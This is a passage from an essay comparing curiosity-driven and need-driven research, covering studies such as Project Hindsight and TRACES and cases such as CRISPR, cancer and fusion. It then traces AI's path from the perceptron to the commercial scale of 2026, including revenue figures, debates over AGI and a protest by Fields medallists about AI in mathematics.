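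The results also depended on how the teams classified and weighted events. The teams classified all eight events that led to the transistor as directed research because they took place at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which had practical aims. They also counted each event equally, which, as IEEE Technology and Society Magazine points out, gives an event in the history of the transistor no more weight than a minor improvement.

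Hindsight's director, an army colonel, recognised some of these problems. He wrote in the final report that people who wanted a better amplifier could hardly have invented the transistor without knowing the quantum theory of electrons in solids. He also warned readers not to treat the results as a verdict on basic science.

Hindsight is better evidence about how to spend money over ten or twenty years. The department's budget for research was about a third of its budget for exploratory development. If a dollar of research had produced as many useful events as a dollar of exploratory development, science would have accounted for about 25 percent of them instead of 9 percent. One possible reason for the gap, suggested in the final report, is that much of what the department paid for as research was really technology. Another is that results from science had not yet had time to reach a weapon.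 Directed basic research took about nine years to reach one, and some undirected research took 20 or more.

### TRACES

The NSF paid for its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES). Volume 1* (1968), in which the IIT Research Institute in Chicago traced the origins of the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites and matrix isolation. Ferrites are compounds that early computers used for memory. Matrix isolation is a way of trapping unstable molecules in frozen gas so that chemists can study them.

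The researchers went back as far as the 1850s and divided events into non-mission research, mission-oriented research, and development and application. About 70 percent of the events were non-mission research, which were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. Ten years before the innovation, scientists had done about 90 percent of the non-mission work.

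TRACES had biases in the other direction. Two of the five innovations, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are mainly tools for scientists, so scientists naturally did much of the work behind them. The researchers also stopped counting once an innovation existed, which left out later improvements by engineers. Their categories also differed from Hindsight's. For example, making a new material counted as technology in Hindsight, but on one reading it could count as non-mission research in TRACES.

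Applying a shorter time window to TRACES gives a rough idea of how much the window matters. Of every 100 events, about 70 were non-mission research, and 63 of those happened more than ten years before the innovation. A study of only the last ten years would include the other seven. If all 30 remaining events took place in those years, non-mission research would make up 7 of 37 events, or 19 percent instead of 70, with the same innovations and definitions.

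But 19 percent is still far more than Hindsight's 0.2 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the different definitions and from comparing weapons with things like the pill.

### Heart and lung medicine

Julius Comroe, a physiologist, and Robert Dripps, an anaesthetist, thought that everyone in this argument had picked examples to suit themselves. They tried to design a fairer study, with money from the National Heart and Lung Institute and two private foundations. They asked doctors to name the most important advances in heart and lung medicine since 1945, then had other specialists vote on the list, and open-heart surgery came first.

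For each of the top ten advances, they asked what people had to learn before it could succeed. Open-heart surgery needed blood typing, anaesthesia, X-rays, antibiotics and about 20 other bodies of knowledge. They traced one of these, the electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, back to Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning in 1752. With the help of consultants, they chose 529 key articles for the ten advances.

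Comroe and Dripps published their results in 1976. In 41 percent of the key articles, the scientists had shown no interest in any disease, and 62 percent of the articles described basic research. They called research basic if the investigator tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, even if the purpose was to treat patients. At least 21 percent of the articles (62 minus 41) must therefore have been both basic and medical, like Pasteur's work on rabies. People often mistakenly quote the 62 percent as the share that came from curiosity. The 41 percent is closer to that share, though it could also include work by people with other practical aims, such as chemists developing plastics for industry.

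Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies but gave up because they could not find a consistent way to decide which knowledge was essential. For example, doctors had long known that giving steroids to a woman about to give birth prematurely helps the baby's lungs, but the treatment became common only after researchers combined the results of several trials. The statistical method for combining them was therefore arguably essential too. A strict definition of essential knowledge reduced every history to the same simple path from laboratory to clinic, and a looser one set no obvious limit on what to include.

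Grant and his colleagues then tried another method. They took recent papers on five advances, found the papers these cited most often, and repeated the process until they had four generations, which took them back about 17 years. Only 2 to 21 percent of the research was basic, but they warned readers not to rely too heavily on this result, partly because basic research is hard to define. Speaking of Research's *In defense of "The Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science"* (2010) accepts that Comroe and Dripps left out details of their method, but calls these omissions minor flaws that others could correct.

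| Study | Who paid | What they counted | How far back | Share from research without a practical aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | US Department of Defense | 710 events behind 20 weapons and other equipment | 1945 | 0.2% |
| TRACES | National Science Foundation | Events behind five innovations | 1850s | About 70% |
| Comroe and Dripps | National Heart and Lung Institute, two foundations | 529 articles behind ten medical advances | 1700s | 41% not medical; 62% basic |
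| Grant and colleagues | Wellcome Trust, British health service | Four generations of cited papers behind five advances | About 17 years | 2–21% basic |

The shares are much higher in the two studies that went back furthest. Each American funder also got a result that supported its own way of spending money, which is a reason to be suspicious of all three results.

The same problem affects research on commercial innovation. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) reviewed eight studies of demand-pull and technology-push. The studies that favoured demand mostly asked managers about recent projects, and managers remember what customers wanted last year better than a scientific result from decades ago. The studies that favoured technology used long histories or national statistics. One followed high-fructose corn syrup from 1932 to 1972 and traced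 it to research on how cells use energy. That research was driven by a medical need unrelated to sweeteners.

A funder needs to know what would happen if it spent a bit more on one kind of research and less on the other. Even a perfect count of contributions would not show this. If a missile needs both Newton's laws and a new alloy, it makes little sense to ask which contributed more.

### From patents back to papers

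Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones found a way to avoid choosing the cases by hand. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017) they linked 4.8 million American patents to 32 million scientific papers through their citations. A patent that cites a paper has a distance of 1. For any other patent,

distance = 1 + the smallest distance among the patents it cites

For example, if a patent for a phone battery cites no papers but cites an electrode patent that cites a chemistry paper, its distance is 2. A paper's distance is measured the same way, starting from the papers that patents cite directly.

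They linked 61 percent of patents to at least one paper. Of the papers that had been cited at least once, 80 percent led to a later patent. Some fields, such as nanotechnology, were very close to patents, while pure mathematics was much further away. Jones told Kellogg Insight that discoveries were leading to practical uses within a couple of decades rather than after 50 or 100 years.

A patent can cite a paper without depending on it, because inventors and their lawyers cite papers partly to define what the patent covers. In *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, Arts and Melluso describe surveys in which inventors said that roughly half to 70 percent of the papers cited in their patents had not been important to the invention. Other inventors had relied on science without citing any papers.

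Arts and Melluso searched the full text of 7.7 million American patents for phrases that had first appeared in a scientific paper, such as "monoclonal antibody". Only 22 percent of the patents cited a paper, but 96 percent used at least one of these phrases. On average, the cited papers were 10 years old, while the scientific ideas used in the patents were 46 years old. A study like Hindsight, which looked back about 20 years, would miss most ideas of that age.

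This method probably overstates the influence of science. A patent for a bag might mention polypropylene just because the bag is made of it. Technology also influences science. Of the phrases that appeared in both patents and papers, 43 percent appeared first in a patent.

Better science seems to go with more valuable inventions. In *Science quality and the value of inventions*, Poege, Harhoff and colleagues (2019) found that patents linked to the best research were worth about twice as much as patents linked to weaker research. The latter were worth about the same as patents with no direct link to science. This may be partly because the best companies hire people who read the best papers.

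These studies leave little doubt that inventors use a lot of science, much of it old. But nobody recorded why the scientists did the work. A paper on how to stop cheese from spoiling counts the same as a paper on black holes, so we can't use the links to measure how much curiosity-driven research in particular has contributed to technology.

### CRISPR

To understand researchers' motives, we need to look at individual cases, and one of the best recent ones is CRISPR, a method of changing genes. In 1987 researchers in Osaka were studying a gene in the gut bacterium *E. coli* when they noticed a short stretch of DNA that repeated several times, with other sequences in between. They did not know what it was for. A few years later Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Alicante, found similar repeats in a microbe that lives in very salty water, and he studied them for years with little funding.

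In 2003 Mojica realised that some of the sequences between the repeats matched viruses that infect microbes. He concluded that the microbes were storing pieces of old viruses as a defence against new infections. Several journals rejected his paper before one published it in 2005.

By then, people with practical aims had also become interested. A group at the French defence ministry reached a similar conclusion in 2005 while comparing strains of the bacterium that causes plague. The food company Danisco sold bacteria for making yoghurt and cheese, and viruses could ruin a whole batch. In 2007 its scientists showed that bacteria became resistant to a virus after adding a piece of the virus's DNA between their repeats. This need-driven research provided the first experimental proof of what CRISPR does.

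Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer found in 2008 that the system attacks DNA, and pointed out that it might be useful for editing genes. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that one of its proteins, Cas9, cuts DNA where a short piece of RNA directs it. Several laboratories had it working in human cells by early 2013. British and American regulators approved the first treatment based on it, for sickle cell disease, at the end of 2023, 36 years after the discovery in Osaka.

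By 2010, scientists already had two working methods of editing genes besides CRISPR, but both required a new protein for every gene, which was slow and expensive. With CRISPR they only had to change the RNA. Without Mojica's curiosity, gene editing would still exist, but it would be far less common. Anyone who wanted better gene editing in 1993 would have been very unlikely to fund his study of microbes in salt ponds.

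### Flexner's argument

Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, argued in his essay *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939) that most of the discoveries that had benefited humanity came from people who wanted to satisfy their curiosity. He recalled asking George Eastman, who founded Kodak, to name the most useful scientist in the world. Eastman chose Marconi, for radio. Flexner replied that Maxwell and Hertz had done all the important work without caring about its use, and that someone else would have built the radio if Marconi had not.

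Flexner concluded that institutions should give talented people freedom and not ask what their work is for. He accepted that much of this work would never be useful, but thought intellectual freedom was worthwhile anyway.

One objection to Flexner's essay is that he picked the successes. For every Maxwell there may have been hundreds of curious people whose work led nowhere, and Flexner did not count them. Someone could write an equally persuasive essay about need-driven research, with Pasteur on wine and Danisco on yoghurt. A fair comparison would have to select research projects before anyone knows how they will turn out.

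In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat followed grants that the NIH made over 27 years. About 10 percent of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30 percent produced a paper that a later patent cited. Basic grants were about as likely as applied ones to have their papers cited in patents.

This is better evidence than Flexner's because it includes the failures. It suggests that, at least in medicine, funders lose little practical benefit by supporting basic research. But it doesn't support his stronger claim that curiosity produces most of the useful discoveries, because even the basic grants came from an agency whose purpose is to improve health.

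### The war on cancer

A large programme with a clear goal can fail, however great the need, if too little is known. In December 1971 President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, after comparing the task to splitting the atom and landing on the Moon. Some campaigners had hoped for a cure by the country's 200th birthday in 1976. The budget of the National Cancer Institute rose from about $230 million in 1971 to about $760 million in 1976, more than doubling even after inflation.

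There was no general cure by 1976, and there still isn't one. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. By 2022 it had fallen by about a third, largely because fewer people smoked and doctors found some cancers earlier, though treatments improved too.

In 1971, cancer researchers' main shortage was knowledge. They did not know what makes a cell start dividing out of control, whereas the engineers behind the Moon landings already had Newton's laws. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that a cancer gene in a chicken virus came from a normal gene in the birds' own cells. Scientists did not find a mutation that turned a normal human gene into a cancer gene until 1982. Companies could then begin to design drugs against the products of such genes. One of the first was imatinib, which transformed the treatment of a form of leukaemia after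 its approval in 2001.

In the early 1970s the cancer institute spent about a tenth of its budget looking for viruses that cause human cancer. It found very few, but it funded much of the virology that later helped scientists find cancer genes and identify HIV. A need-driven programme can therefore fill gaps in basic knowledge, though it may take decades longer than its sponsors promised.

Doctors sometimes made progress without understanding the disease. By the early 1970s, the best hospitals could cure about half of children with the most common childhood leukaemia, mainly because doctors had tested combinations of drugs. The cancer drug cisplatin came from a biophysicist who was studying how electric fields affect bacteria in the 1960s. His platinum electrodes were releasing a substance that stopped the bacteria from dividing. By the end of the 1970s, cisplatin was curing most men with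 advanced testicular cancer.

The most important knowledge about lung cancer was already available. Researchers had linked the disease to smoking in 1950, and governments could have prevented many deaths by acting sooner.

### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. It could provide a lot of power with almost no carbon emissions, and governments have paid for research on it since the 1950s. Supporters often blame the slow progress on a lack of money, usually citing an American plan from 1976.

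The Energy Research and Development Administration drew up that plan and tied the date of a demonstration power plant to the budget. With the largest budget that scientists could use effectively, the plant would run in 1990. Smaller budgets would delay it to 1993, 1998 or 2005, and if spending stayed roughly where it was, the plant would never be built.

Congress did not pay for any of the faster options. Spending on magnetic fusion, the approach the plan covered, reached about $470 million in 1984 and had fallen by half by the late 1990s, before adjusting for inflation. In 1986 the government finished a $372 million fusion machine in California and shut it down without running any experiments on it.

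But the dates in the plan also assumed that the physics would work out. A fusion plant has to keep a very hot gas, or plasma, dense enough for long enough. For a plasma that keeps itself hot, the requirement is roughly

n × T × τ ≥ 3 × 10²¹

where n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature in thousands of electronvolts, and τ is how many seconds the plasma holds its heat. With 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre and a temperature of 15, or about 170 million degrees Celsius, τ has to be about two seconds.

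In 1976 nobody could predict τ, a measure of how long the plasma holds its heat, for a large machine. When physicists used more powerful heating a few years later, the plasma lost its heat faster, and doubling the heating power cut τ by about 30 percent. In 1982 a German team discovered by accident that above a certain power the plasma could switch to a state that held heat about twice as long. Future machines depend on this effect, which was unknown when the planners chose their dates.

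The best result from a magnetic machine in the 1990s came from the Joint European Torus in England, which in 1997 produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. In December 2022 an American laboratory using lasers got more energy out of the fuel than the lasers put in, 3.15 megajoules from 2.05. The equipment drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment was still far from a power plant.

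Lack of money also limited what researchers learned. The walls of a fusion power plant would have to survive years of bombardment by neutrons. Researchers have known this for decades, but governments put off building a neutron source powerful enough to test the materials properly. With a budget like the one in the 1976 plan, we would probably know much more about fusion by now, but it is much more doubtful that we would have had a power plant by 1990.

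Private investors have recently become more optimistic. The Fusion Industry Association counted about $9.8 billion of investment in fusion companies by July 2025, $2.6 billion of it in the previous year. Later deals took the total above $10 billion by early 2026. The best-funded company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, was building a machine and hoped that in 2027 it would produce more power than it takes to heat the plasma.

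Fusion investors hope to sell electricity, an incentive that already existed in 1976. New knowledge later helped attract their money. In 1986 two physicists at IBM in Zurich discovered a new class of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Manufacturers eventually learned to turn them into tape for much stronger magnets. Other things being equal, the fusion power from a given volume of plasma grows with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives 16 times the power. A company can therefore pursue the same goal with a much smaller and cheaper machine.

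### Budgets for basic research in 2025 and 2026

The US government has been the largest funder of American basic research for decades, but its share has fallen to about 40 percent. Companies pay for about a third, mostly in fields close to their products, especially drugs.

In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half, to $3.9 billion, and the NIH's by about 40 percent. Congress rejected nearly all of these cuts in early 2026. It gave the NSF about $8.75 billion, roughly 3 percent less than the year before, and the NIH about $48.7 billion, slightly more than before. But the agencies had cancelled thousands of grants during 2025. Courts restored some, but many projects had lost staff or stopped.

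Other governments are planning to spend more. China spent about 250 billion yuan (roughly $35 billion) on basic research in 2024, and the amount has been growing by about 10 percent a year. Basic research makes up about 7 percent of China's research spending, compared with about 15 percent in the United States. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed €175 billion for its 2028 to 2034 research programme, nearly twice the current programme's budget. The programme covers both basic and applied research.

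The effect of these decisions on technology will be hard to judge. If useful ideas take 20 years or more to reach a product, cuts made in 2025 would do most of their damage in the 2040s, long after the people who made them have left office. Other countries would share the loss, because their companies use American discoveries too.

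## How artificial general intelligence went from curiosity to industry

### The Navy and the perceptron

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters a computer program that learned, in about 50 attempts, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed it at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, and called it a perceptron. According to The New York Times, the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk and be aware of their own existence.

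Rosenblatt wrote in 1962 that he mainly wanted to find the principles behind natural intelligence, and that inventing intelligent machines came second. But the Navy hoped for machines that could interpret pictures, and the CIA later studied whether a perceptron could pick out ships and planes in aerial photographs. Like Langmuir at General Electric, Rosenblatt was a curious researcher whose funder had a practical need.

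A perceptron takes several input numbers, x₁ to xₙ, such as the brightness of points in an image. It multiplies each by a weight, w₁ to wₙ, and answers yes if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

where θ is a threshold. After each wrong answer, the training procedure adjusts the weights to bring the sum closer to the correct side of the threshold. Rosenblatt proved that this procedure finds suitable weights if any exist.

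Sometimes no choice of weights and threshold gives the right answers. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should answer yes only when exactly one of them is 1. Then its weights, w₁ and w₂, must each be greater than its threshold, θ. Because it should answer no when both inputs are 0, θ can't be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are 1.

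Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published many results like this in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). Networks with several layers can solve the problem, but nobody had a good way to train them yet. American funders increasingly preferred a rival approach, in which programmers wrote the rules for reasoning by hand. Neural networks, the family of systems that grew out of the perceptron, lost most of their support.

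### The Lighthill report

Much of the money for AI research based on hand-written rules came from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later renamed DARPA. From 1962 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider ran its computing office. He gave large grants to a few groups, including one at MIT, and largely let them choose their own problems. He expected the armed services to benefit from better computers eventually, but many of the researchers were following their curiosity. In 1969 Congress required defence research to have a direct connection to a military function, and the agency began asking for results it could use.

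In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician who did not work in AI, to review the field. In his 1973 report, Lighthill approved of using computers to automate particular tasks, because industry needed this, and to model the brain, because this might help scientists understand it. He saw little value in general-purpose robots, which were supposed to connect the two. So he accepted both need-driven and curiosity-driven research, and objected to work that he thought served neither purpose.

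His main technical criticism was that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones because the number of possibilities grows too fast. In chess, for example, a player typically has about 35 legal moves. Looking four moves ahead means checking 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, sequences, and looking eight moves ahead means checking more than 2 trillion.

Lighthill was right about the computers of 1973, but he could not tell the council what much faster machines would make possible. AI research survived at only a few British universities after the cuts. Geoffrey Hinton, who studied neural networks for his doctorate at Edinburgh, could not find a suitable job in Britain afterwards and moved to California.

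### Strategic Computing

The next surge of money came from rivalry between states, much as Dafoe's theory would predict. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason. American officials feared losing their lead, and in 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over the following decade.

Through the programme, DARPA promised the army a self-driving vehicle, the air force a computer assistant for pilots and the navy a system for managing battles. Its underlying aim was general progress in machine intelligence, and it planned for faster chips, better software and military applications to arrive together.

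By 1987 the army's vehicle could follow a road at up to about 20 kilometres an hour, but changes in light and shadow could confuse it. Programs built from hand-written rules worked on narrow problems but were hard to extend. A new head of DARPA's computing office cut the AI budget sharply in the late 1980s, and the agency gave up on the vehicle. The Japanese project ended without producing the thinking machines it had promised.

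This is unusually good evidence about how effort affects results, because fear of Japan, rather than a breakthrough in AI, had raised the budget. The money helped companies develop computers with many processors, and DARPA said that a scheduling program used to move supplies in the 1991 Gulf War had repaid the agency's investment in AI. But it did not produce general machine intelligence, even with a demanding customer and plenty of skilled staff.

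### Small grants in Canada

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a way to train networks with several layers. They had support from the US Navy's research office and a private foundation. The method, called backpropagation, calculates how much a small change in each weight w would change the network's error E. It then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

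new w = w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step, and ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with the weight. Repeating this over many examples gradually improves the whole network.

There was some commercial demand for the results. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun and his colleagues built networks that read handwritten numbers, and by the end of the 1990s banks were using them to read a substantial share of American cheques. But for most problems other methods did as well with less computing power, and neural networks fell out of fashion again.

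Hinton had moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked the military's role in funding American AI. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, now called CIFAR, helped pay for his position. In 2004 the institute agreed to support a small programme he led on neural networks and perception. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, joined the programme. Its budget was around half a million dollars a year, much of which paid for researchers and students to meet.

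CIFAR had no product in mind, so its grants are one of the clearer cases of curiosity-driven funding in AI's history. Their effect is less clear. In 2006 Hinton's group found a way to train deeper networks by preparing one layer at a time, which renewed interest in the field, but within about six years researchers found they could usually skip this step. The more lasting benefit was probably a group of people who knew how to train neural networks when better hardware arrived. Myers's work on biomedical researchers suggests that creating such a group quickly, by paying people to change subject, can be very expensive.

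Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, like the researchers in Canada, had kept working on neural networks, and in 2011 it won a contest for recognising traffic signs. The revival would probably still have come without CIFAR, perhaps a few years later.

### What gamers paid for

To draw a video game, a computer has to work out the colour of millions of points on a screen many times a second. The calculations are simple and mostly independent, so chip designers can speed them up by putting hundreds of small processors on one chip. Gamers wanted more realistic pictures and bought new chips every few years. By 2012 Nvidia, a leading maker of these graphics chips, had sales of about $4 billion a year and was spending about $1 billion of that on research and development.

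Neural networks need much the same arithmetic as computer graphics. Each layer multiplies a long list of inputs by a large table of weights, and a graphics chip can do thousands of these multiplications at once. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics chips for other purposes. The company hoped to sell chips to scientists and engineers, and neural networks were a tiny part of that market. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported that a graphics chip could train some networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor.

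In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a contest in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their network, now known as AlexNet, had 60 million weights. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs for five to six days, using two gaming graphics cards that cost about $500 each when new. The correct category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the next-best entry.

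The photographs were also a spillover, because people had put them online for their own reasons. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had organised thousands of online workers to label them for research.

A rough comparison shows how much the gamers had contributed. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ calculations. A top supercomputer of 1984, the Cray X-MP/48, cost about $15 million and could do at most 800 million calculations a second, so it would have needed almost 19 years to train AlexNet. DARPA's entire $1 billion would have bought about 66 of these machines, which together could have finished in between three and four months, running perfectly. That would have left no money for mistakes, staff or a million digital photographs, a collection nobody had at the time.

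DARPA could therefore hardly have bought the 2012 result in the 1980s, even if its managers had known exactly what to build. Demand for games made that result possible, which fits neither of the views this history is meant to test very well. Profit drove most of the improvement in chips, as the incentive view would predict, but none of the buyers was trying to pay for AI.

### Revenue and computing power

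After 2012, companies could see a use for neural networks in products they already offered, such as image search, speech recognition and advertising. In 2013 Google paid $44 million for a company that consisted of Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever. The following year it bought DeepMind, a London company whose founders openly aimed to build AGI.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit aiming to build artificial general intelligence, and its founders said they wanted to share the benefits widely. By 2019 its managers had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, more than donors would give. They created a profit-making arm and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI's stated purpose had not changed, but it now needed investors who expected a return.

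OpenAI's researchers soon had better evidence of what the money would buy. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that the error of a language model, a network trained to predict text, fell in a regular way as they used more computing power. Roughly,

L = k / C^0.05

where L measures how badly the model predicts text, C is the computing power used in training and k is a constant. Ten times as much computing power therefore reduced L by about 11 percent. This sounds small, but the models gained useful abilities as their predictions improved.

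This made p, the chance of success, much easier to estimate in the earlier formula for a firm's decision, p × V × M − C, where C is the cost of the research. An investor in fusion in 1976 had no comparable rule for predicting how well a larger machine would hold its heat. Demand for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, also gave companies a much better idea of the size of the market.

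From then on the process could feed itself. A better model attracts more customers, their payments buy more chips, and the chips make it possible to train a still better model and to serve more people. A simple model shows when this would continue. Suppose a company's revenue is

R = b × C^a

where C is its computing power and a and b are constants, and that it spends a fixed share s of its revenue on computing at a price P per unit. If a is less than 1, each expansion brings in proportionally less revenue than the last, and computing power settles at

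C = (s × b / P)^(1/(1−a))

If a is one half, halving the price of computing would eventually quadruple the company's computing power and double its revenue, but growth would then stop. To keep growing, the company would need even cheaper chips, better methods that raise b, or outside investors. If a is greater than 1, the loop can accelerate without any of these once the company is large enough. Nobody has a reliable estimate of a, and it may change as competitors copy each other's products.

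Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* cites an OpenAI employee's figure that the price of using AI models fell by 99 percent in 18 months, a decline that took solar power nearly 40 years. It adds that large technology firms also had reason to invest because AI would bring business to the cloud computing services they already ran. Demand for AI also exceeded what they could supply.

### Spending in 2026

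AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies reached $100 billion by July. Even in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Todd describes as especially aggressive, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year at that time.

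Anthropic's accounts show the loop at work, and also its cost. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, the company's updated filing for its share sale gives these figures:

| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | About 144% | About 47% |
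| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

The company mainly blamed the loss on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. It would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion without the $2 billion in charges it recorded for matching its employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million, so customers were getting some of the benefit of better technology.

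Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals around 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Current sales don't justify commitments on this scale, so the company must expect far larger sales later. Investors seem to expect this too. In November the company sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

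Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and with the purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Investors don't have to care about that purpose, but their money funds it, just as the Navy's money let Rosenblatt pursue his interest in the brain.

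The largest technology companies also fund AI with the large profits from their older businesses in shopping, advertising and cloud services. At the start of 2026, Amazon planned to invest about $200 billion during the year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion, much of it in data centres and chips.

Government spending aimed directly at AI is much smaller. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, many of them drones, in its 2026 budget. In 2025 it gave four AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic took in about $200 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres in 2025. In the 1960s the Pentagon paid for most American AI research. Military rivalry still affects AI policy, but commercial investors now pay for most of the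 computing power.

### What the systems can do, and whether it is AGI

The strongest AI systems of December 2026 can prove theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades, write and repair large computer programs, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Todd reports that in September they scored 94 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. He had predicted 32 percent by the end of the year and was more optimistic than most.

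The gap was even wider for unsolved problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its system had solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Todd thinks it probably has, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

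Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, but more accurate than superforecasters or the public. Developments they predicted in six months generally took six to 18 months. Outsiders had some reason to discount these predictions, since company leaders have an incentive to exaggerate. In this period, the funders who expected to gain the most were also among the best informed. But 18 months is a short test, and optimistic forecasts will look good whenever progress speeds up.

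Whether these systems count as AGI depends partly on the definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet that standard without being able to do all the intellectual work that people do, because "most" allows many exceptions. Someone who defines AGI as the ability to make original discoveries could reasonably say that it has arrived, while an employer who wants to replace everyone in an office could just as reasonably say that it hasn't.

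Reliability is another source of disagreement. The evaluation group METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds 80 percent of the time. Todd reports that this length reached three hours in April 2026, eight months before most forecasters expected. He thought his own prediction of six hours by the end of the year was on track. But a worker who failed one in five tasks of that length would need a lot of checking, and the tasks are mostly in software, where it is fairly easy to tell whether a result is right.

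People also disagree about whether to judge AI by its abilities or its effects. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on employment or total economic output (GDP). Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that AI will spread through the economy much as electricity and the internet did. They have argued elsewhere that AGI is not a milestone, because no particular level of ability would suddenly transform the economy. On their view, even a system that passed every test would take years to change how hospitals or governments work. This is a good reason not to infer economic effects from test scores, but we can learn little from it about what the systems can do.

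The disagreement is also social. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a conference where many people expected human-level AI soon, while sceptics elsewhere thought AI was practically useless. The sceptics' position is hard to reconcile with the mathematical results of 2026 or with $100 billion of revenue.

The definition of AGI now has commercial consequences. Under an October 2025 agreement, an independent panel would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether it had.

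### The dispute over mathematics

Mathematicians often choose questions out of curiosity, but the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of principles by mathematicians, also lists the wish to solve practical problems among their reasons. AI companies now work on many of the same questions, and Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, explains that they are racing to solve the most famous ones to show what their models can do. When OpenAI's system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points, the company called it the first time AI had "autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field", as quoted by Futurism.

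Mathematics also makes good training material. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. A company can therefore have a model attempt millions of proofs and reinforce the methods that produce valid ones, without paying an expert to check them. According to The Next Web, the Leiden Declaration gives automatic checking as the reason technology companies are attracted to mathematics.

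Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a protest. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems. They argue that a solution used to be a sign of new insights, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. A company that treats the problem as a benchmark can stop once it has the answer.

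They also say that companies rush to announce results before anyone has isolated the new ideas or properly credited earlier work. They worry about students, who develop their skills on problems that AI may soon solve first. Tao's signature is especially significant because he had long been optimistic about AI and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier.

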